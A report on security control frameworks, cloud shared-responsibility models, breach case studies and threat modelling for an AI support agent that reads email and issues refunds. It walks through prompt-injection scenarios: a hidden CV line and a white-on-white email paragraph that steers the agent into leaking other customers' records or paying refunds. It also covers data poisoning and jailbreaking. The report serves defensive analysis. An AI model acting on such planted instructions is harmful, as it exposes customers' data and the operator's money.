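# Security control frameworks and shared-responsibility models for AI systems

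## What are control frameworks and shared-responsibility models?

A security control framework is an organised set of safeguards for computer systems, with rules for choosing among them and checking that they work. A shared-responsibility model is a provider's public statement of which safeguards it supplies and which its customers must supply. Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, have used both for years. Security bodies and vendors are now adapting them to products built on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots.

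These terms are older than AI systems, and an ordinary example is enough to explain them. A company keeps its customers' orders in a database and wants only certain people to be able to read them.

### From a control to evidence that it works

A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a stated risk. If the risk is that an unauthorised person reads the order records, the obvious technical control is a database that refuses access to anyone without permission. A rule that a manager reviews the list of permitted readers every quarter is an organisational control, because no machine enforces it.

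A control catalogue is an organised list of controls from which an organisation selects. The most important one for this report is Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has twenty families of controls. Its entry AC-3, access enforcement, covers limiting who can read a database. STIG Viewer's online copy, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, gives the core of AC-3 as "enforce approved authorizations for logical access to information and system resources". In the same copy, AC-6, least privilege, limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access that their tasks require. Neither entry names a product or a setting, because both must apply to any system.

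A baseline is the minimum set of controls from a catalogue for a class of systems. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains three, for systems where a breach would cause low, moderate or high harm. An organisation rates the possible harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and the highest rating determines the system's class. An order database rated moderate for confidentiality and low for the other two is therefore a moderate system. AC-3 is in all three baselines, but AC-6 is only in the moderate and high ones. Role-based access control, an extension of AC-3, is in none of them, and an organisation adds it if its own risk assessment shows a need for it.

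Adding, removing and adjusting controls in this way is called tailoring, and NIST expects a written reason for each control that an organisation drops. Tailoring also covers control inheritance, which means relying on a control that someone else operates and has had assessed. For example, if a central IT department already runs a login system, the database team need not build another. But NIST leaves the owner of the inheriting system to decide whether the inherited control is good enough, which becomes important when a supplier operates that control.

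An overlay is a published adjustment of a catalogue or baseline to a particular technology or use. When many organisations would tailor a baseline in the same way, an overlay lets one group do the work for all of them. NIST's *Overlay Overview* describes it as a broadly supported starting point for specific circumstances. Part of the work is filling in details that the catalogue leaves open. For example, one extension of AC-6 forbids certain software from running with more privileges than the person who runs it, but NIST doesn't specify which software. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a page from the US government's programme for approving cloud services, applies the restriction to all software except what the organisation has explicitly documented. A reporting program that a clerk runs on the order database could then read only what the clerk may read.

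A configuration benchmark lists exact settings for a product, each with a pass-or-fail test, and so gives administrators the specific instructions that the frameworks above leave out. (In AI, "benchmark" usually means a test of a model's ability.) The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes more than 100 configuration benchmarks, which volunteers, vendors and its own staff draft and debate until they agree. Tenable's *CIS Microsoft SQL Server 2022 Database v1.0.0 Level 1 Database.audit*, a file for automated checking, includes an item on the built-in guest user. The guest must not have permission to connect to any database except a few system databases, where the one-line command that removes the permission cannot work.

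Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, has another setting for the same purpose in RDS, its managed database service. Each database has a field that records whether it is open to the internet, and a database fails AWS's *rds-instance-public-access-check* if the field is true. AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon RDS* ties this check to item 2.2.3 of a CIS benchmark and to two NIST controls on information flow and network boundaries. AWS ties a different check, on whether backup copies are private, to AC-3 and AC-6. So an access policy that takes one sentence in the catalogue is implemented through several settings, and a setting can serve more than one control.

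Assurance is evidence that controls exist and work. It ranges from a company's own checklist to an independent audit, and NIST's baselines require more of it as the stakes rise. The low, moderate and high baselines all include control assessments, but only the moderate and high ones require independent assessors, and only the high one includes penetration testing (a staged attack). Automated checks take little effort and are repeatable, but they have limits. CIS marks some of its recommendations "Manual" because no tool can settle them and a person has to look. AWS warns that its check for public backups can keep passing for up to 12 hours after someone makes a backup public.

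### What a cloud customer still has to do

So far, one company has run the whole system itself. If it rents part of the system, someone has to decide which controls each party is responsible for, and that depends on how much the company rents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) distinguishes three service models by what the customer controls in each.

Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing, storage and networks and installs its own operating system and programs. The company with the order database would set up SQL Server itself, so it would be responsible for shutting out the guest user and patching the operating system. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and the customer brings only its application. A managed database such as RDS is close to this. Amazon looks after the servers, while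 the customer decides whether the database is open to the internet. Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application, such as web-based email. A company that keeps its orders in a rented sales application doesn't manage the database and only decides which of its staff get accounts and what those accounts can see.

The customer's duties shrink at each step but never reach zero. According to Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training page for users of its cloud, the customer always keeps responsibility for its data, its user accounts and access rights, the devices its staff use, and the settings it chooses. Microsoft has an interest in where the line falls, because it is describing the limits of its own liability to customers. Still, the line follows a reasonable principle, which is that whoever can change something is responsible for it. For example, Mell and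 Grance's SaaS customer is not responsible for patching the servers because it has no access to them.

The accountable party is the one party that must answer for an outcome, even if others do the work. If the company hires a contractor who leaves the order database open to the internet, the contractor made the mistake, but according to Microsoft, the company cannot transfer accountability for its data.

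### The layers of an AI service

Microsoft extends the same scheme to AI with three layers. The AI platform comprises the infrastructure, the model and any built-in safety filters. The AI application is the product that connects to the platform. AI usage is what people in the customer's organisation do with the application. Putting the model and the servers in one layer makes sense for a company that sells them together, but it obscures the boundary between them when one company trains the model and another hosts it. Similarly, a single application layer doesn't distinguish the part of the software that takes actions. Five layers are more useful, and a hypothetical but ordinary case shows who operates at each.

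A retailer rents a support assistant from a software vendor. The vendor's product uses a cloud platform to call a model trained by a separate developer. The assistant reads the mail that customers send and has two tools, one that searches the retailer's order records and one that issues refunds of up to $200. Because it takes actions through these tools as well as answering questions, the assistant is an agent.

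| Layer | What it contains | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, including its learned tendency to refuse some requests | The developer (model provider) |
| Hosting platform | Servers that run the model, access keys, content filters | The cloud platform |
| Agent software | Code that sends text to the model and carries out the tool requests that come back | The software vendor (application provider) |
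| Application | The support product: its standing instructions, its screens, its connections to mail and orders | The software vendor |
| Customer data and use | Customer mail, order records, staff accounts, refund policy | The retailer (AI customer) |

When an email arrives, the agent software assembles the prompt, a single text containing the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the two tools and the customer's message. The cloud platform runs the model on this text, and the output may be a reply or a request to use a tool. If the output is a request to search for an order, the agent software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This continues, perhaps with a refund along the way, until the model produces a reply to the customer.

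The vendor is both a customer and a provider, since it buys a platform service from the cloud company and sells a finished application to the retailer. A two-column division of duties cannot show this dual role. For example, Microsoft lists protection against prompt injection among the tasks that "you", the customer, typically handle. In a chain of four companies, "you" could mean the vendor or the retailer.

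### Three attacks on AI systems

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input, directly or through a document the model reads, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. A customer of the retailer could try the same by emailing a request for a $200 refund worded to look like the vendor's instructions.

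Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from or looks things up in. An attacker might plant false or malicious documents in a training set, or change an article in a help library that the assistant consults. The tampering can affect every later answer that draws on the poisoned data.

Model theft is copying a model without permission. Attackers can do this directly by stealing its weights, the numbers set during training that hold everything the model has learned. They can also do it more slowly by sending the model many questions and training an imitation on the answers.

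### Why AI is hard to fit into a framework

Many of the older controls still apply. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) maps many existing CIS safeguards directly onto AI systems, including inventory, account management, logging and supplier supervision. The retailer's order database needs AC-3 whether or not an AI reads it. The difficulty comes from three features of the model itself.

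Instructions and data reach a model through one channel. The telephone network once had the same flaw, which let callers control the switches by whistling certain tones. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how a redesign fixed this by sending control commands on a different channel from the voices. Database programmers use a similar method to prevent SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They fix the command in advance and pass in the user's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. Schneier groups prompt injection with these problems. David C accepts the resemblance but thinks it is dangerous to rely on, because an LLM has nowhere to separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts the next one. Developers can label outside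 text, such as an email, as data, or train the model to rank real instructions above anything in that text. These measures make attacks harder, but he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

In a control framework, the AC-3 access check happens at the database. It can establish whether the assistant's account may read order records, but not whether a particular search began with the vendor's instructions or with a sentence in a stranger's email, because either request arrives with the assistant's own valid permission. David C therefore puts more weight on limits in ordinary code around the model. A $200 ceiling in the refund tool's code holds whatever the model produces, while an attacker could persuade the model to ignore a ceiling written only in the prompt.

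The same input can also give different outputs. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a malicious email tricks the assistant one time in a hundred. A tester who sends it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no failure, and an attacker can keep sending it. Turning off the random draw would only partly help, because an attacker can reword the email in endless ways. The field in the Amazon database, by contrast, is either true or false and reads the same on every check.

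Finally, the supplier can change the model's behaviour without the customer doing anything. CIS lists "provider-driven model updates" among the risks particular to LLM systems. Cloud providers have always updated their software too, but the settings customers were responsible for stayed the same, and customers could check them again. AWS's test for public databases, for example, runs when the database's configuration changes. If the developer replaces the model behind the retailer's assistant, the retailer's configuration doesn't change, so a check of that kind wouldn't run, even if the new model acts on a deceptive email that the old one ignored.

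## How did cloud security get its standards, and how well did they work?

Cloud customers also spent years without agreed checks on their own settings. Amazon began renting out storage and servers in 2006, and CIS published its first configuration benchmark for a cloud provider in 2016. In the meantime, other bodies wrote catalogues, questionnaires and certification schemes, so customers could ask about a provider's security long before they had a standard way to test their own part of the work.

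### From catalogue to benchmark

Cloud computing drew wide notice among security specialists in 2008, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*. Some of them founded the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, at the end of that year, and it published its first guidance in April 2009. CSA released version 1.0 of its Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for cloud services, on 27 April 2010, according to the press releases in its *All Articles*. The Matrix cross-references older standards, so a provider that already meets one of them can reuse much of the work. The current edition has 197 control objectives in 17 domains, by Cyber Compliance Watch's count, and CSA has since extended it to AI.

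A catalogue doesn't tell a customer which controls a particular provider has, so CSA released the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ) in October 2010. It had more than 140 questions that a customer or auditor might ask, according to Dark Reading's *CSA Rolls Out Security Trust and Assurance Registry on Cloud Providers*. The registry, STAR, publishes providers' answers, so that a provider can answer once instead of filling in a new form for every customer. It opened around the turn of 2012. Google, Microsoft, Verizon, Intel and McAfee had announced in November 2011 that they would take part, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Press Releases*.

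At first STAR listed only providers' claims about themselves. CSA added a certification by outside auditors in 2013 and an attestation by accountants in 2014. Both are still offered at the scheme's second level, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*. The certification builds on ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and lasts three years. The attestation builds on SOC 2, a type of report that accountants write on a service company's controls, and lasts one year. The first level is still a self-assessment, which providers update every year. CSA now has a version of STAR for AI as well. The registry passed 100 entries in 2015 and had reached 1,500 by November 2021, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

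Governments and standards bodies were also working on cloud security. NIST finished its definition of cloud computing in September 2011, after two years of drafts. The White House set up FedRAMP that December so that federal agencies could share one security assessment of a cloud service. ISO/IEC 27017, published in December 2015, adds guidance for cloud services to the international code of practice for security controls. Much of that guidance is in separate entries for the customer and the provider. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published its own catalogue, C5, in February 2016. An auditor tests the provider against C5, and the provider must also disclose where it keeps data and which country's authorities can demand it.

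CIS published its Amazon Web Services Foundations Benchmark in the same few months. Woolf's *Announcing Industry Best Practices for Securing AWS Resources*, a post on Amazon's security blog, describes it as the first set of practices from CIS for an individual cloud provider. By then CIS had been writing benchmarks for operating systems and other conventional products for 16 years.

Customers waited ten years from Amazon's first services, eight from the year when security specialists took notice, and six from the Matrix. The start of wide use is harder to date. *Getting Critical* (Walden and Michels, 2022) cites surveys in which 90% of companies used cloud services by 2020, and puts the whole rise at a little over ten years. If use was already wide by 2010 or 2012, the wait from that point was four to six years.

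Those figures measure the wait for an agreed benchmark, but some customers could test their accounts earlier. The security company Tenable had offered its own configuration audit of AWS accounts for more than two years when CIS published its benchmark, according to *Nessus Receives CIS Certification for Amazon AWS Foundations Benchmark*. So a customer could run pass-or-fail checks by early 2014, but they were one vendor's opinion of good practice, and an auditor had no reason to prefer them to another vendor's.

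### How a CIS recommendation works

Anyone may join the group that writes a CIS benchmark. As CIS describes the process, experts first agree on the scope, then write and test working drafts. CIS announces the draft, the group goes through the comments, and the benchmark is published after a final review of about two weeks. Vendors also take part. Montville's *Making Security Happen*, CIS's announcement of the AWS benchmark, names Amazon among the contributors. Amazon knows its own settings best, but its involvement also gives it a say in what its customers will have to do.

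Every AWS account comes with a root user, a login that can do anything in the account. An access key lets a program log in as that user. One recommendation in the first version, reproduced in *Securing the cloud through industry consensus* (Sandage, 2016), is that no such key exist. The rationale is that anyone who steals the key controls the whole account, and that without it people will create more limited users for everyday work. To audit this, the administrator downloads a report on the account's credentials and confirms that both key fields in the root user's row read FALSE. If either reads TRUE, the administrator signs in as root and makes the key inactive, which can be undone if a forgotten program depends on it, and then permanently deletes it.

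Two auditors who follow these steps on the same account will get the same answer. Software can follow them too, and AWS published a rule for automatic checking alongside the benchmark. The benchmark's first version had over 40 recommendations, divided into two levels. Montville describes Level 1 as measures that have a clear benefit and don't interfere with the technology, and Level 2 as stricter measures that might interfere with it.

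The current benchmark is less mechanical than this example suggests. Version 5.0.0, from CIS (2025), has 63 recommendations and marks 28 of them as manual, including 15 of the 16 on monitoring, such as checking that someone would notice a change to the access rules. CIS also expects exceptions, and an organisation may decline a recommendation if it documents why. A failed item can therefore be a deliberate choice, so an auditor has to read the reasons as well as the score.

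CIS warns that an outdated version can give wrong results, especially for cloud services, because those services change often. AWS's table of versions shows how much the contents have changed. Version 1.2.0 required passwords to contain a symbol and expire within 90 days, and CIS later dropped both rules. Version 1.4.0 lacked the check for databases open to the internet. By April 2026 the benchmark had reached version 7.0.0, according to Tenable's *CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations v7.0.0 L1* (2026).

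Earlier versions of the CIS benchmark for Amazon Web Services recommended that customers encrypt the files they kept in Amazon's storage service. In January 2023 Amazon began to encrypt all new files automatically, so customers no longer had to do it themselves, and CIS removed the recommendation, as Mondoo's *What's New in CIS Amazon Web Services Foundations 2.0* explains.

### How a customer inherits a control

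A CIS benchmark covers the customer's side of a cloud service. Customers can't inspect the provider's side themselves, but FedRAMP gives federal agencies a way to rely on it. The provider writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control in the relevant NIST baseline, and an independent assessor tests the controls. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the assessment, but each must still accept the risk for its own system.

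The plan also records who carries out each control: the provider, the customer, both, or another authorised service that the provider rents. From this, the provider draws up a customer responsibility matrix, which lists what the customer must do to complete each control.

Suppose an agency keeps its order records in a rented sales application, and the application's vendor rents servers from a larger cloud company. The physical access control in NIST's catalogue (PE-3) covers locks and guards at the data centre. The cloud company operates it, the vendor inherits it, and the agency inherits it through the vendor, so neither the vendor nor the agency has to do anything. The vendor and the agency share responsibility for account management (AC-2). The vendor builds the screens for adding and removing users, but only the agency knows when a clerk has resigned. If nobody at the agency removes the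 clerk's account, AC-2 fails there even though the vendor and the cloud company both passed their assessments.

AWS uses a much shorter formula for the same division. Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware, networks and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. For a rented server, according to CIS, this includes the operating system, the applications and the configuration of the firewall that AWS supplies. The formula is difficult to apply to a control like the firewall, which AWS builds and the customer configures. A matrix can give each of them a separate task for the same control, but the formula sets one boundary for the whole service. It also doesn't specify how secure the firewall's default settings should be.

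CIS's *Advancing Hardened Systems in the AWS Cloud* cites a survey in which 88% of respondents had trouble keeping responsibilities clear under a shared model. CIS offers help with this problem, so it has a reason to quote a high number. But the confusion is a real danger, because a customer who believes the provider performs a task will not perform it.

### Capital One: a customer's configuration

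On 22 and 23 March 2019, an outsider copied data on credit card customers and applicants from the cloud storage that Capital One, a large US bank, rented from Amazon. Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The attacker took 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers, according to Willkie's *Capital One announces data breach; FBI arrests suspected hacker* (2019). The bank did not discover the breach until an outside researcher wrote to it on 17 July, almost four months later.

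According to the FBI's criminal complaint, a misconfigured firewall let the attacker's commands reach one of the bank's servers, which returned the login credentials for the firewall's account. The attacker could use these to copy more than 700 folders of data. The credentials came from Amazon's metadata service, which supplies each rented server with the temporary credentials it needs. At the time, a single ordinary web request was enough to get them, and the service couldn't distinguish a server's own requests from those it passed on for a stranger.

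Following the CIS benchmark would not necessarily have prevented this breach. Version 1.2.0, the current one in March 2019, had no recommendation on the metadata service. Its rule against access policies that grant full administrative rights did not cover an account that could only read several hundred folders. Amazon released a safer metadata service in late 2019. It requires a server to open a session before asking for credentials, and a misconfigured firewall will usually not pass on the type of request that opens the session. Tordella's *What's new in the CIS v2.0 benchmark for AWS* reported in 2023, four years after the breach, that CIS recommended the new service from version 2.0.

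The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), Capital One's regulator, fined the bank $80 million in August 2020 because it had failed to assess the risks properly before moving major systems to the cloud and had been slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). The move began around 2015, according to Willkie's *OCC fines Capital One $80 million for cloud security violations* (2020). Fox Rothschild's *Capital One Fined $80M for Shoddy Public Cloud Security* (2020) notes that the OCC also faulted the design of some network controls. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the OCC found the bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses". The Federal Reserve gave the board of directors 90 days to submit a plan for better risk management, CIO Dive reported.

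The regulators held the bank accountable, and neither order penalised Amazon. In October 2019, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had protected their customers against this kind of attack years earlier. Both views are defensible, because the bank had misconfigured its firewall and given it too much access, but Amazon had designed the service that let an attacker use such a mistake to obtain working credentials.

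### Snowflake: an optional safeguard

Snowflake rents out data warehouses, large databases that companies use for analysis. Starting in April 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to many of its customers' accounts and copy the contents. Snowflake and Mandiant, a security firm it had hired to investigate, notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. The criminals copied call and text records of nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, about 110 million people.

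Mandiant's *UNC5537 Targets Snowflake Customer Instances for Data Theft and Extortion* (2024) found no sign that the attackers had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Malware on the computers of customers' employees and contractors had collected the passwords, in some cases as early as 2020, and the customers had never changed them. The accounts also lacked multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), which Snowflake offered but did not require.

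Under the usual division of responsibility, the customers were at fault, because they always manage their own user accounts. But when a hundred or more organisations omit the same safeguard, the product's default is part of the explanation. Snowflake seems to have reached the same conclusion. In July 2024 it let administrators require the second factor for all their users, and in September it announced that human users in accounts created from October onwards would need one by default. In December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins. Customers remained responsible for their user accounts, but these changes made it much harder to omit the safeguard by accident.

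### Microsoft Exchange Online: a provider's failure

In May and June 2023 a group that the US government links to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated and published *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board counted 22 organisations and more than 500 people among the victims, including the US Secretary of Commerce. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

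When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. The intruders had obtained a signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key was for consumer accounts, but an error in Microsoft's software made the mail service accept it for government and company accounts too. Customers had no setting that would have stopped this. Multi-factor authentication did not help, because a forged token skips the login.

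The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand after the process caused an outage, and had not yet built a system to replace them automatically. Microsoft also could not establish how the intruders had obtained the key.

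The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its analysts had written an alert based on a log that records each time someone opens a mail item. Microsoft included that log only in a more expensive licence, which the department had. Victims on the standard licence were responsible for monitoring their accounts but had no access to the log that would have shown the theft. In July 2023, after pressure from the US government, Microsoft agreed to give standard customers these logs at no extra charge.

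The case also shows a limit of control inheritance. Microsoft's online office services had FedRAMP authorisations, and agencies that relied on them had followed the rules. Assessors check a sample of a provider's controls at intervals, so they can miss one forgotten key. When an inherited control fails, it fails for every customer at once. The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations periodically and hold special reviews after serious incidents.

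### Do certificates and benchmarks reduce breaches?

The research company Gartner predicted in *Is the Cloud Secure?* (2019) that "through 2025, 99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault". Gartner had not counted failures by cause, although articles and sales material often repeat the number as if it had. Even an accurate count would be a limited guide to how much providers matter, because it would depend on how the counter classed cases like Snowflake's, where the customer left off a safeguard that the provider had made optional. It would also give the Exchange Online intrusion the same weight as a single company's misconfigured server.

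No published study appears to compare breach rates between cloud customers who follow a CIS benchmark and similar customers who don't, or between providers with and without a STAR or C5 audit. The closest evidence comes from insurance claims. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Organisations that applied standard secure configurations to their systems were about six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't, the largest difference for any control in the study. The British government reports 92% fewer insurance claims among organisations that have the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic certification scheme.

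Both results are correlations. A company that hardens its servers probably also patches them and employs competent people, so some of the difference would remain without the benchmark. Certificates may also appeal most to the companies with the most to hide. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found this on the early web, where sites with a widely used privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The issuer's requirements were lax, and dubious sites had the most to gain. A cloud audit is far more demanding than that seal was, but the direct evidence is still better for configuration checks than for certificates. That evidence also fits how the checks work, since a failed check shows the administrator which setting to change.

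## How are the threats to an AI system worked out?

An administrator can act on a failed configuration check because someone has already decided which attacks the setting should stop. CIS's volunteers did much of that work for cloud accounts. An AI assistant that reads email from strangers and pays refunds has no agreed list of settings, so the companies that build and use it have to work out the attacks themselves. Security engineers call this threat modelling. They describe a system, preferably before anyone builds it, and ask what could go wrong, who could cause it and who would be harmed.

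The analyst usually lists what needs protecting, draws how data moves through the system, marks where trust changes, identifies the likely attackers and their aims, derives threats from the drawing, and ranks them. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that develops web standards, recommends starting early, while the design is still easy to change, and repeating the work as it develops. It also advises against trying to list every possible threat, because nobody can work through or maintain such a list.

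### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The retailer's assistant has four assets: the order records, the money the refund tool can pay out, the access keys the vendor's software uses, and the retailer's ability to answer its mail. The order records include data about customers who have never written to the assistant, so a list of its users would omit them, although they would suffer most from a leak.

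A data-flow diagram shows outside parties, programs, data stores and the flows between them. W3C suggests drawing the flows before adding trust boundaries, the lines where data passes between parties or programs with different privileges or responsibilities. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of an agent called OpenClaw, used three questions at each boundary: what attacker-controlled data crosses it, what privileged operation follows, and which component sits in between. The answers for the assistant are as follows.

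| Crossing | What an attacker could control | What follows | Component in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An email enters the agent software | The whole text, including parts a person wouldn't see | The text joins the vendor's instructions in the prompt | Mail connector |
| 2. The prompt goes to the cloud platform | The email's share of the prompt | The model processes everything as one text | The platform's access check and content filter |
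| 3. The model's output comes back | Any tool request, indirectly | The agent software carries out the request | The code that interprets tool requests |
| 4. A search reaches the order records and returns results | Gift messages and delivery notes typed at checkout | The results join the prompt | Search tool |
| 5. A refund request reaches the payment system | The order number and amount, through the model | Money leaves the retailer | Refund tool, with its $200 ceiling |
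| 6. The reply goes to the sender | The reply's wording, through the model | Records or promises reach a stranger | Mail connector |

Crossings 3 and 4 are easy to miss. The model's output comes from a supplier that the vendor pays, but its content depends partly on whoever wrote the email. The order records belong to the retailer, but customers typed some of the text in them.

### Attackers, their access and their knowledge

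NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), usually cited as AI 100-2 E2025, is the main aid for this step. The current edition, from March 2025, covers predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, and generative AI, which produces text or images. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it lists four broad attacker goals: putting the system out of service, corrupting its results, extracting private information, and getting it to do something its operators forbid.

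The most likely attacker of the assistant has only an email address. This person can put text into the prompt and read the replies, but cannot see the model's weights or the vendor's instructions. They probably want money or other people's data. A second attacker might have stolen the vendor's access key.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a study of payments by AI agents, distinguishes the access an attacker must have from knowledge that only makes an attack easier or more likely to succeed. The vendor therefore gains a little by keeping its instructions secret, but anyone who can send an email can still attempt an attack.

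NIST's classification covers attacks on AI in general. It doesn't identify which of them would reach the retailer's refund tool, or which the retailer should deal with first.

### Deriving threats with STRIDE

STRIDE is a list of six threat types that Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft. It has no numbered editions, although other researchers have published many variants. The analyst goes through the diagram and considers each type at each element or flow:

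- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, such as a customer whose address the attacker forges.
- Tampering is altering data or code. Hidden instructions in an email tamper with the prompt.
- Repudiation is denying an action that nobody can prove, such as having asked for a refund.
- Information disclosure is a leak, for example of another customer's orders.
- Denial of service is making the system unusable, perhaps with a flood of long emails.
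- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one shouldn't have. An outsider who can steer the assistant has, in effect, gained the use of its refund tool.

According to *TRACE* (2026), a survey of threat-modelling methods, STRIDE covers conventional components well at low cost. However, it produces very long lists for complicated diagrams, doesn't rank the threats, and depends on the quality of the diagram. Its six threat types also don't address whether an action was authorised. That gap is the most serious for the assistant, because a hidden instruction leads it to run a search or issue a refund, which it has permission to do.

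Several researchers have reinterpreted the six types for AI. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes data poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop its restrictions. The OpenClaw audit split tampering in two, because untrusted text can enter the prompt and untrusted data can steer the tools. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines a STRIDE analysis of a healthcare assistant with two lists of known AI attacks, ATLAS and OWASP's. The resulting threats fell into three groups: ordinary attacks on the platform, technical attacks on the model, and manipulated conversations.

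### Checking against known attacks

ATLAS is a public record of attacks on AI systems, kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It lists tactics (what an attacker wants to achieve at each stage), techniques (how the attacker tries to achieve it) and case studies. The May 2026 release has roughly 101 techniques under 16 tactics, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. A September 2025 version had 66 techniques under 15 tactics, and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). That version also introduced a maturity label for each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that a technique has worked in a research setting, which is less worrying than an attack on a real company.

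ATLAS has limits that follow from its purpose. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which sets out Cisco's own framework, criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks, having gaps on systems of agents and not prescribing controls. MITRE has been working on the gaps on agents. It added agent techniques in September 2025, and in February 2026 its threat research centre, MITRE CTID (2026), traced attacks on OpenClaw to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE's better-known catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, also added AI-focused techniques.

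The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer community, publishes shorter lists. The current Top 10 for LLM Applications, from OWASP (2026), came out on 3 August 2026. SC Media gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
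9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency, which means giving an AI more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, was sixth in the 2025 edition. OWASP says the compilers of the new edition tested the experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents. This is an improvement, but the ranking is still for LLM applications in general. Improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to other software without checking it, is last on the list, but for the retailer it is the weakness at crossing 3, which most of the serious attacks have to pass through.

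OWASP has a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which includes agent goal hijacking, where an attacker replaces the agent's task with another. *MCPThreatHive* (2026), a paper on attacks through agents' tool connections, calls both lists too general to describe attacks that combine several tools.

Ken Huang published MAESTRO, a framework specifically for agents, on the Cloud Security Alliance's blog in February 2025. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent and argues that STRIDE and the OWASP list cannot follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. *ATAG* (2025) criticises MAESTRO and similar frameworks for often favouring high-level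 models over working practice. The observability layer could still prompt the retailer to ask whether anyone could later find out why the assistant had issued a refund.

### The assistant's threats, ranked

Suppose an email asks about a late parcel. A second paragraph, written in white on a white background under the signature, looks like a notice from the vendor. It instructs the assistant to look up all of last week's orders and include them in its reply.

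A person reading the email would see only the question. The agent software extracts the text without its colours, so both paragraphs reach the model (crossings 1 and 2). If the model follows the second paragraph, it produces a search request (3). The agent software runs the search with its own valid permission and adds the records to the prompt (4). The model then writes a reply containing other customers' names and addresses, and the mail connector sends it (6). An attacker could use a similar paragraph to request a refund instead (5).

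The leak is the worse outcome. Unless someone has limited the search tool, one email could expose many customers, and the sender can write again from another account. The $200 ceiling applies to each refund, not the total, so 100 successful emails could cost $20,000. But the retailer would see the money leaving and could switch off the refund tool, whereas it can't take back customer addresses it has sent to a stranger.

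The table scores each threat's likelihood and damage from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. A damage score of 3 means that many customers' records leave the company, 2 means a loss of money or of one customer's details, and 1 means delay, cost or missing evidence. When threats tie, the one with the higher damage score comes first.

| Threat | STRIDE type | Crossings | Likelihood × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
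| Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send out other customers' records | Information disclosure | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Instructions in an order's gift message do the same when a search returns that order | Tampering | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The developer replaces the model, and the new one obeys emails that the old one ignored | None fits well | 2, 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
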